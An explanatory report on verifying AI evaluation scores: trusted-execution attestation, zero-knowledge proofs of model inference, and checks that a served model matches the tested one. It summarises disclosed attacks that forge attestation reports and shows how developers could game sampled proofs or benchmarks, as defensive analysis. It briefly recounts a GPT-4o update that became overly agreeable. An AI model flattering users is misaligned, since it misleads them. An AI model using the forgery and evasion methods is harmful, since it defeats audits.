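5. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the values they expect. Tarn does the same. If anything differs, they stop.
6. Tarn encrypts Plover's weights so that only this TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with the questions.
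7. The program runs the test. The chip then signs a final report with the score and the digests of everything that went into it.

While the program runs, the chip encrypts everything it writes to main memory, so the machine's owner should see only scrambled data. Simplified, the final report might look like this:

| Entry | Value | What a customer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip certificate | valid | The maker's public key |
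| Software | 8d20 | The digest of the published test software |
| Weights | 5f1c | Plover's manifest |
| Configuration | a83e | Plover's manifest |
| Tokenizer | 0b97 | Plover's manifest |
| Questions and marking rules | 64be | The digest the auditor published |
| Score | 81.2 | Nothing |

If Tarn had tested a stronger, unreleased model, the digest of its weights would differ from the one in Plover's manifest. The customer has nothing to compare the score with, and believes it only because the other entries show how the machine produced it.

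### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed their system for parties who don't trust one another. The developer won't reveal its weights, and the auditor will show its test only to a regulator. Users want to know that the model they are using passed the test, and an outside company owns the computer.

The regulator and the auditor first agree on the test. If the model is too big to test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the developer loads it into a TEE that quantises it and signs a report linking the digests of the original and the smaller copy. The developer and the auditor then load the model and the test into a fresh TEE, which runs the test in a closed-off compartment and produces one overall score. The signed report goes into a transparency log, where users can find it. The last stage links the report to the model that users talk to.

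The paper's text describes the signed report as covering the score, but in its pseudocode the chip signs only the digests of the model and the test. This is presumably a slip, but a system built from the pseudocode would let anyone put a different score next to a genuine report.

The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These had no GPU, so the researchers used a copy quantised to 4 bits. They ran the model on 500 prompts from each of three tests inside the TEE, on ordinary processors without a TEE, and on a GPU. The accuracy column shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

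| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, four cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no TEE, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Moving from a GPU to ordinary processors raised the cost far more. The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without a TEE. By the paper's prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At the TEE's speed, 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

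These overhead figures are already out of date. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a GPU with its own secure mode might reduce the overhead to a factor of five, but the measured overhead is much lower. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured a throughput loss of 17.7 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1 percent for a larger one. A test would therefore need about a quarter more computing time, which is hardly a reason to avoid a TEE. Model size is a more serious obstacle, because the largest models need many GPUs at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation of today's secure modes, and Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next goal.

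The TEE doesn't seem to have lowered the scores. The same 4-bit model scored 52.6 and 48.6 percent outside it, and the researchers attributed the differences to random sampling. The 16-bit model did better because it had more precise weights and could process more text at once. A signed report that links a quantised copy to its original therefore doesn't show that the two would score the same.

### Audits with several secret-holders

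A real audit might involve more parties than this, with one firm owning the weights, another the questions and a third the software that grades the answers. According to *Cove*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, earlier designs needed a new protocol for each such arrangement. Cove instead offers reusable steps that an auditor can combine into a longer procedure. Each step is a computation in a TEE with its own signed report.

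For Plover, one step might quantise the weights, another run the questions on the quantised copy and another mark the answers. A customer could follow the digests from each report to the next, much as they would follow the links in a TAIBOM bill of materials. The chain would establish the score only if every report in it was valid.

Cove's developers describe three uses, including one in which two parties verify each other's claims about capabilities. They have built a working version of a simpler use, a test with confidential questions. It runs on TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, through a platform called dstack. *Dstack* (2025) presents the platform as a way to move protected programs between TEEs from different makers.

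Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, tried the idea on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. They ran it on a secure NVIDIA GPU in Google's cloud, using questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, marked the answers. The setup hid the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and five rows of test data.

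Each side also had to make sure that the other's code wouldn't leak its secret. The design lets a party hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. But Gemini relied on internal Google components that were too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted the set-up even though not all of the code could be inspected or screened. The researchers found that legal agreements and code review held them up more than computing costs did.

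### From a valid report to a score of 81.2

Suppose that Plover's report passes every check. To conclude that Plover scores 81.2, the customer also has to accept five things:

- A genuine chip made the report.
- The chip's isolation held, so nobody outside could read or change the test while it ran.
- The program was the published one, and it does what it should.
- The weights were those of the Plover that customers download.
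- The test was the right one, and it measures what the customer cares about.

The measurement of a program is only a digest, so a customer can tell which software ran only if they or someone they trust can rebuild it from the published source and get the same digest. In the Gemini trial, nobody outside Google could do this for the operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input.

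The measurement may also leave something out. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks this is perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. She cites the security firm Trail of Bits, which stressed in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service that settings can change what a program does without changing its measurement. Plover's test program might have a setting for the number of attempts at each question. If the measurement doesn't cover that setting, Tarn could give Plover five attempts and count any correct one, and the report would still list 8d20.

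The digests identify the tested weights fairly well, provided that somebody compares them with the manifest, the test used the full-size model, and the program computes the digests sensibly. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed scheme can give two different models the same digest even if the hash function has no flaw. For example, if the program hashes only a list of twelve numbers, the digest will be the same whether the model arranges them as three rows of four or two rows of six. A report on Plover's published files also does not show whether Tarn's online service runs those files.

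The right test can still give a misleading score. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of the 31 models it examined. If Plover had been trained on the questions, the TEE would correctly report 81.2 and the customer would still expect too much of the model. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, which is a good reason to use a TEE even if both sides are honest. Tarn could also run the test many times and publish only the best report, since a score on 500 questions can easily move by a few points from run to run.

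### Forged reports without opening the case

The customer usually can't examine the chip, so they have to trust that it is genuine and that its isolation works. The chip's maker is a trust root, because anyone who holds its certification keys could vouch for a chip that doesn't exist. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust any chip, but would require far more computation.

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections using software alone. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. Tom's Hardware reported that it gives a malicious cloud host access to the memory of protected virtual machines and lets the host forge the reports that customers rely on. The attack interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up, before the protections are in place, and worked every time. XCA's *Mior*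 (2026) describes another software-only attack, from September, that corrupts the same routing and can also forge valid reports. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a January attack of the same name that damages the integrity of protected machines on five generations of AMD processors without reading their memory.

Makers can often repair such flaws with new firmware. The chip's report includes the firmware version, so the verifier can reject reports from old versions. This defence fails if the secret behind the signing key leaks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only way to extract that secret from one generation of AMD's server chips. AMD's chips use the secret to derive the signing key for each firmware version, so anyone who has it can sign reports that appear to come from up-to-date firmware.

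A genuine report may also come from the wrong machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to the connection that delivers it. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none stopped an attacker from showing a client a legitimate server's report and then receiving the client's data on another machine. The auditor's secret questions could therefore reach a computer that nobody had checked.

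### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers disclosed three attacks that someone who can open the server can carry out for very little money. One group disclosed Battering RAM, and the other disclosed WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack uses a small circuit board, called an interposer, placed between the processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
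|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September | 30 September | 28 October |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer kind |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Technologies defeated | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Guarantee that fell | Protected memory stays private and unchanged | Only a genuine TEE can sign a report | Only a genuine TEE can sign a report (Intel), and protected data stays private |

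Intel's SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine. All three attacks exploited the way server chips encrypt memory. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value, so someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise values without decrypting them. WireTap and TEE.fail used this to recover keys. Battering RAM made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which let the attackers reach data that the chip should have kept separate. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that an earlier version of SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte.

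The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, and Intel's own checking software accepted the forged reports. The TEE.fail attack also required control of the machine's operating system, and it took three minutes, according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Earlier researchers had put the price of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

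They took signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign a report with any contents. They defeated dstack, the platform under Cove's prototype. They also presented a secure-mode report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran AI programs with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

Intel and AMD did not treat these attacks as faults in their products. Intel (2025) replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access, and it declined to issue an entry in the public register of security flaws. It added that some newer processors have an optional integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to its position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory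 Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations, for the same reason.

A repair for existing chips is unlikely, since Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption with an update. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a newer attack, in which a small board drops writes to memory so that the processor goes on using old data. This is a kind of replay inside the machine, and it works because the encryption keeps data secret but can't show whether it is current. The researchers used the attack to forge reports on TDX. The board takes minutes to install and, unlike the TEE.fail equipment, doesn't slow the memory down.

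### When the developer owns the machine

Cloud customers can reasonably accept the risk of these attacks, because the attacker would be a dishonest technician or an intruder who would have to get past locks, cameras and colleagues. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names possible sources of such an attack, such as data-centre maintenance staff and state surveillance.

If Tarn tests Plover on its own servers, Tarn is the adversary. It can open the case in private, spend a month on the attack and throw away the evidence. It also has a motive, because a few extra points on a benchmark may be worth far more than $1,000. Tarn could use a physical attack to read the auditor's secret questions and train on them. Or it could extract the signing key from one of its servers and write the whole report itself, with the correct digests and any score it liked. The report would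 pass every check because it would carry a genuine chip's signature. The chip's maker can revoke a key once it learns that somebody has extracted it, but Tarn would have no reason to tell anyone.

Some designs don't cover a developer testing its own model on its own hardware. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), for example, uses TEEs to issue certificates about the properties of models and datasets, but assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware and that the model's owner doesn't collude with the service operator. Those assumptions are sensible for a marketplace on a public cloud, but not when the developer controls the hardware.

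The industry's main response has been to prove who manages a machine. AMD can give a cloud company its own signing key for its machines, and Intel has proposed certificates in which owners list their machines. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a version that works across chip makers. An organisation signs each chip's unique number, and the verifier looks for that number in the chip's report. This adds about five milliseconds to the check. An attacker with a stolen key still can't pass off their own server as one of the organisation's, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

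That protects customers from strangers impersonating a well-guarded cloud. It doesn't help if the well-guarded building belongs to Tarn, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. Tarn and its auditor would do better to rent a machine from a company that neither controls, because an attacker would then also have to corrupt that company's staff.

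In the Gemini trial, Google made the model, owned the machine and ran the services that signed and checked the report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this last role requires extra trust in Google. They also argue that a cloud company could defeat a TEE only by colluding with the chip's maker. The physical attacks undercut that argument, because a cloud company willing to open its own servers could carry them out without the maker's help. Nothing suggests that Google did so, but a sceptic who doubted its claims about Gemini's safety would still have to trust it not to have tampered with the hardware.

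Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that a cheat would have to break all of them to get a consistent false score. This would make secrecy weaker, because the weights and the questions would leak if any one chip were compromised. The extra chips would also do little to stop a developer that owned every machine, because the TEE.fail team used the same interposer on Intel's and AMD's chips.

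## Evaluation results backed by mathematical proof

A signed report from a chip is weak evidence if Tarn owns the server, because Tarn can open the case and tamper with the chip. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on the chip. Tarn publishes a value that commits it to Plover's exact weights, runs the test on any computer, and then publishes a proof that those weights produce the reported answers to the test questions. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

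### Commitments, soundness and zero knowledge

The value that fixes the weights is a *commitment*. Like an ordinary digest, it prevents Tarn from later finding different weights that match it, but it also lets Tarn prove facts about the weights without publishing them.

A proof system is *sound* if a developer has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) puts that chance at about 3 in 10³⁷ for a 32-layer model, provided that the verifier checks every layer. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Several of the fastest proof systems are sound but not zero-knowledge.

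Checking a computation can take less work than repeating it. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose Tarn claims that W × X = Y, where W holds some of Plover's weights. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r and compares Y × r with W × (X × r), which takes far less work than computing W × X. If Y is correct, the two sides always match. If any entry is wrong, the chance that they match is at most 1/p in arithmetic modulo a prime p, or about one in two billion for the 31-bit primes that some of these systems use. Tarn must fix Y before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose a wrong Y that passes.

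This simple check requires the verifier to have W. Full proof systems instead use related random checks on committed values, so Tarn does not have to share the weights.

Tarn could not prove a false score even if it tampered with every server it owns. But the verifier has to trust that nobody can break the underlying cryptography, that the checking program has no bug, and that the proved equations describe the model correctly. Some systems also need public parameters generated from secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

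### The 2024 design

Researchers had already proved test scores for simpler models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) mentions a proof of a decision tree's accuracy on 5,000 images that took 250 seconds. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, extended the idea to almost any standard model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover.) Their design works as follows:

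1. The developer converts the model into a list of equations. This produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the test in the ordinary way and keeps the questions and answers.
3. For each question, the developer makes a proof that contains a digest of the weights.
4. The developer bundles the proofs into an *evaluation attestation*. The bundle can include every answer, so that readers can work out the score themselves, or the developer can add a further proof that reveals only the score.

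A customer who later receives an answer from the model can ask for a proof of that answer and compare the digest of the weights in the proof with the one in the attestation. In South and colleagues' "predict, then prove" approach, the customer gets the answer immediately and the proof when it is ready.

The main obstacle was the time and storage needed to generate proofs. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, generating the proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. Checking the proof took 2.69 seconds.

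### What a proof costs in 2026

Proof systems work on whole numbers, while models normally run on floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds at every step. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimated in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that proving the main floating-point multiplications for a single token (a word or piece of a word) of Qwen2.5-14B would take about 67 days. Proving the same multiplications with whole numbers took 95 seconds for one of the model's 48 blocks, which works out to about 76 minutes for all of them.

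Developers therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove the score of that version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) found that the converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. Conversion changed the scores of two Qwen3 models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by at most 1.6 points. A proved score of 81.2 might therefore be a point or two off for the version of Plover that customers run.

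These are measured times for models of different sizes:

| Model | What the proof covers | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | One pass over 16 tokens | 32 processor threads | About 104 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B | One inference | One NVIDIA A100 | 620 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | A text of 4,096 tokens | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
| Llama-2-70B | Five of 163 parts of one pass | 256 processor threads, 2 TB of memory | 1,259 seconds |

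The GPT-2 figure comes from Yoon and colleagues. The Llama-2-7B figure is for zkLLM, a 2024 system whose proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check.

At zkLLM's speed of 620 seconds per proof, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 620,000 seconds, or about 7.2 days, to prove on one graphics card. If each answer were 200 tokens long and every token needed its own proof, it would take 200 times as long, or almost four years. Because all the answers exist before the proving starts, the developer could finish sooner by dividing the work among many cards, but the total cost would not fall.

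Newer systems avoid most of this multiplication. Once an answer is complete, the model can process the whole text in one pass and compute which token should have come next at each position, so one proof can cover every token. Solberg's system does this, and its 92.5 seconds of proving cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. At that rate, proving 1,000 texts of 4,096 tokens would take about 26 hours and cost $64. But each proof is 134.8 mebibytes, so the whole set would fill about 130 gibibytes and take one processor core more than five hours to check.

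Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. According to the paper's calculations, a developer with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, or 20 tests of 1,000 questions each. The system therefore suits open models such as Plover better than closed ones.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA H100. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so proving its inference takes much less computation than its size suggests. FlashProve handles texts of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second, and each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default, a proof checks only the one token that follows the text, which would be enough for a multiple-choice question.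 A thousand such questions, each filling the 1,024 tokens, would take about two and a half hours.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model. That is a heavy overhead for a chat service, but probably acceptable for a test that a developer runs once per release.

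The totals for 1,000 questions are projections from much smaller measured runs. Published figures also often mix measurements with projections. Wang measured complete blocks only for very small models on an ordinary processor, and the 68 seconds per block at GPT-2's size is a projection for a graphics card. Estimates of proving speed go out of date quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview from November, gives 86 to 174 tokens per minute for a leading system that proves whole texts, while Solberg's run from the same month works out to about 2,650 tokens per minute, though without zero knowledge.

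### Proving only part of the work

A developer can save time by proving only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the model's work into chunks. The developer commits to all the values that pass from one chunk to the next before a random draw decides which chunks to prove. The developer must always prove the first and last chunks, because they connect the computation to the question and the answer.

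Lim and Yong tried this on Llama-2-70B in September 2026. They divided one pass into 163 chunks and proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random. The proof was 4.34 mebibytes and took 46.3 seconds to check. Proving took 1,259 seconds, not counting the time to run the whole-number version of the model. That run took 97.4 percent of the total time, which works out to about 13 hours. This was a single run with room for only eight tokens, so it shows that the method works at this size, but not that it is practical.

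If one of the 161 middle chunks is false, the draw has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9 percent, of including it. It would take 160 independent audits to have a 95 percent chance of catching a developer who cheats this way every time. A test with many questions provides many audits, but a developer can cheat on only some of the questions. If Tarn falsified one chunk in each of n answers, and every answer had its own draw, the chance of escaping detection would be (158/161)ⁿ. That is 39 percent for 50 false answers, enough to raise a score on 1,000 questions by five percentage points, and about 2 percent for 200.

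Lim and Yong can also pack several questions into one proof. On a small model, packing twelve together cut the proving time per question from 99 seconds to about 15. But the twelve questions share one draw, so the verifier has a twelfth as many chances to catch cheating in a test packed this way.

An outsider has to supply the randomness after the developer has committed. If the draw depends only on the developer's own commitments, a dishonest developer can change them and redraw until the sample misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, and with the Llama-2-70B settings, even the first draw would usually miss it. The prototype is not zero-knowledge, and it uses test parameters that aren't secure against whoever generated them.

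Other schemes tolerate some errors by design. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples pieces of an ordinary floating-point run, so the developer doesn't need a whole-number version of the model. At the default settings, just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens could be wrong in every response and still pass the checks. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. The scheme is designed to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and it explicitly doesn't cover small changes to the output. It is a poor fit for test scores because the score of a 200-token answer may depend on the one token that names the chosen option, which is only half a percent of the answer.

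*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The developer commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the values along a few random paths from the answer back to the question, and the verifier recomputes each step on those paths. The main guarantee applies when a developer substitutes a model that behaves very differently from the real one. Only experiments and a conjecture support the scheme's resistance to subtler cheating. A developer who wants a few extra points on an evaluation would more likely substitute a similar model, such as a copy of the real one trained a little longer on the test questions, and the guarantee is weakest in that case.

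### What a full proof rules out

Suppose Tarn proves every step of every answer, and a customer checks all the proofs. This is how that affects the ways Tarn might cheat:

| What Tarn might do | Does the proof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Change an answer or skip part of the computation | Yes |
| Forge the result by tampering with the server | Yes |
| Publish 91.2 when the answers earn 81.2 | Yes, if the proof covers the marking or the customer can mark the answers |
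| Leave out questions that Plover got wrong | Only if the customer compares the proved questions with the full test |
| Repeat the test until a lucky run gives a higher score | Only if the answers involve no chance, or an outsider chooses the random seed |
| Test a stronger model than the one it sells | Only if the customer links the commitment to the product |
| Train Plover on the test questions | No |
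| Choose an easy or irrelevant test | No |

South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. The proof, like a chip's report, would still be valid if Plover had memorised the answers.

The best defence against a developer tailoring its model to the test is to make it commit to the weights before it sees the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes such a protocol, in which the client also commits to the test in advance and so can't change it after seeing the developer's commitment. The client then reveals the questions, and the developer loses a deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised. According to the paper, the core design is sound but gives no formal guarantee about accuracy on other data.

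Ordinary statistics can partly fill that gap. If the client drew the 1,000 questions at random from a larger secret pool, a score of 81.2 percent would put Plover's score on the whole pool within about 2.4 points of that figure, with 95 percent confidence. It wouldn't show how Plover handles questions unlike those in the pool. Tarn has now seen these 1,000 questions, so testing its next model will require new ones.

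Tarn could also sell different weights from those it tested. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies particular weights, not a marketing name. Some proofs don't even identify particular weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) warns that a proof may show only that some set of private weights would produce the output, so the verifier needs to know that those weights are the declared model's.

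In Solberg's system, the link is easy to check for a model that customers can download. A published program converts the original weights to whole numbers, and anyone can recompute the commitment from those numbers. If the commitment for a customer's copy of Plover matches the one in the proof, Tarn tested that model.

If Tarn sells access to Plover but keeps the weights secret, the customer has no weights to convert. They can instead ask Tarn to prove its answer to one of their questions and check that the proof uses the same commitment as the test. That proof covers only one answer, so Tarn could still use a cheaper model for the others.

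## Whether the model being served is the one that was evaluated

A customer who uses Plover over the internet has no files to hash. They send Tarn's server a request containing the name "plover" and get text back.

That name refers to a whole service, whose answers depend on the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation), the filters that block some requests, the settings that control how the model picks its words, the serving software and the hardware. Tarn can change any of these overnight without changing the name. The 81.2 on Plover's card was measured on the combination that Tarn ran on the day of the test.

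### Stable names and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define *referential stability*, the property a model's name needs for the model's evaluation score to remain useful. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that somebody reaches through the identifier i in circumstances c, such as a particular date, region and account. A context C is a set of circumstances, for example those of every European customer during 2026. The identifier is referentially stable in C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C.

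An identifier can be stable in a narrow context and unstable in a wider one. A Git branch name may refer to the same commit for an afternoon, but it is designed to follow the newest commit. A commit hash is stable everywhere because Git computes it from the content.

A claim is *bound* if its identifier is stable wherever people rely on the claim, and *unbound* if it isn't. "Plover refuses to write phishing emails" combines two assertions, that Tarn or somebody else tested a configuration that refused, and that customers who ask for Plover get that configuration. An unbound claim can be true of the configuration that was tested, but if a second laboratory repeats the test in June and Plover writes the email, nobody can tell whether the first laboratory made a mistake or Tarn changed the service.

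Regulators also have trouble establishing which version of a model was served. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they don't say how large the difference has to be. A new system prompt is surely a material difference, but moving the same weights to a newer graphics processor usually isn't.

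### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Some providers offer dated model names, called snapshots, for developers who want to stay on one version. Using a snapshot resembles pinning a file, except that the customer has no digest to compare. OpenAI's API also returned a short code with each answer, in a field named system_fingerprint. OpenAI said the code identified the configuration that served the request, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of a change.

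Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. For each measurement, they sent the same prompt 100 times from one American account with the same settings, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
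| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

No model name, including the four dated snapshots, was stable enough to support a claim about which model was being served. If an auditor had recorded the code from one request to the steadiest of them, and a customer had compared it with the code from another request picked at random from the same two months, the codes would have matched less than one time in five.

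The researchers counted codes and didn't compare the answers returned with them, so these figures don't show how much the models' behaviour varied. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what determines the code. A new value might mean new weights, or that the request reached a different group of servers running the same weights with slightly different software. A constant code wouldn't have done much to prove that the model was unchanged either, because OpenAI fills in the field itself and customers can't recompute it.

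The field did show roughly which snapshot a general model name pointed to. The name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's statement that it sent gpt-4o requests to that snapshot. Even this use is disappearing, since OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

### Updates, special versions and substitutes

When a provider changes the model behind a name, it is often trying to improve it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and it rolled the update back within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested its behaviour a week earlier couldn't tell from the name whether their findings still applied.

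Sometimes the change is unintentional. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks, during which the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

A provider can also serve different versions to different people on the same day, perhaps to test a change on some users or to comply with one country's law. The best-known case of a special version dates from April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The voters had judged an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The version that people could download ranked 32nd.

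Meta had disclosed the experimental version in small print, and the leaderboard's label for it included the word "Experimental". The score was genuine, but most readers would have attributed it to the released version. If the score record had included a digest of the tested weights, anyone could have found the mismatch by comparing it with a digest of the released weights, which Meta published.

Resellers have a more obvious motive for serving the wrong model, because a cheaper one saves them money on every answer. They take a customer's request for a well-known model and pass it on, often charging less than the developer or serving countries where the developer doesn't sell. The customer can't see where the request goes.

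In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services using LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services that offered GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

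The results don't show that nearly half of the offers were fraudulent. In four of the 11 mismatches, the tool identified a newer or more expensive model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A seller trying to cut costs would be unlikely to make that substitution, and some of these results may be errors by the tool. On six test services that the researchers built, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest cases and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a finding of substitution but doesn't prove it.

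Even a correct match didn't mean that the official model's score applied to the resold one. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly. The three resellers' versions averaged about 37 percent, even though LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have limited how long the model could reason.

The problem persists with newer models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a November study, compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Answers to knowledge questions differed noticeably from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap resellers and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time even if price made no difference. When the researchers repeated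 the test 11 to 18 days later, a noticeable difference appeared or disappeared in seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model.

Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. They may have been adding hidden text to the customer's prompt, or only inflating the count. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which, and their method doesn't identify the model behind a reseller.

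### Serving from attested hardware

Tarn could serve Plover from inside a trusted execution environment. The signed report would need to cover the digests of the weights and settings, and the environment would sign each answer with a key tied to that report. If the reports from Plover's evaluation and the live service both list the weights as 5f1c, the customer can connect the score to the service. An update, a special version or a substitute would each change the report, so Ristea and Mavroudis regard the report as a stable identifier by construction.

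The loss of speed is not the main obstacle to using the secure mode. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 with and without it. The secure mode cut throughput by 15.38 percent with one request at a time, but by only 2.88 percent with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a busy service runs. A provider could also absorb the larger losses measured in the 2026 benchmark of the same chip.

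Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main barrier. Providers need particular hardware and must give customers a way to learn the expected measurements, which works best if the serving software is open source. A provider that makes money by quietly substituting models has no reason to do any of this.

The weaknesses of attested evaluation also apply here. If Tarn owns the servers, it can attack the chip and forge the report, and Ristea and Mavroudis accept that attestation fails against a provider who controls the whole set-up. Attestation is much better suited to a reseller that rents its machines from a large cloud company. The report also covers only what is inside the protected environment, so Tarn could add a filter on another server without changing the report.

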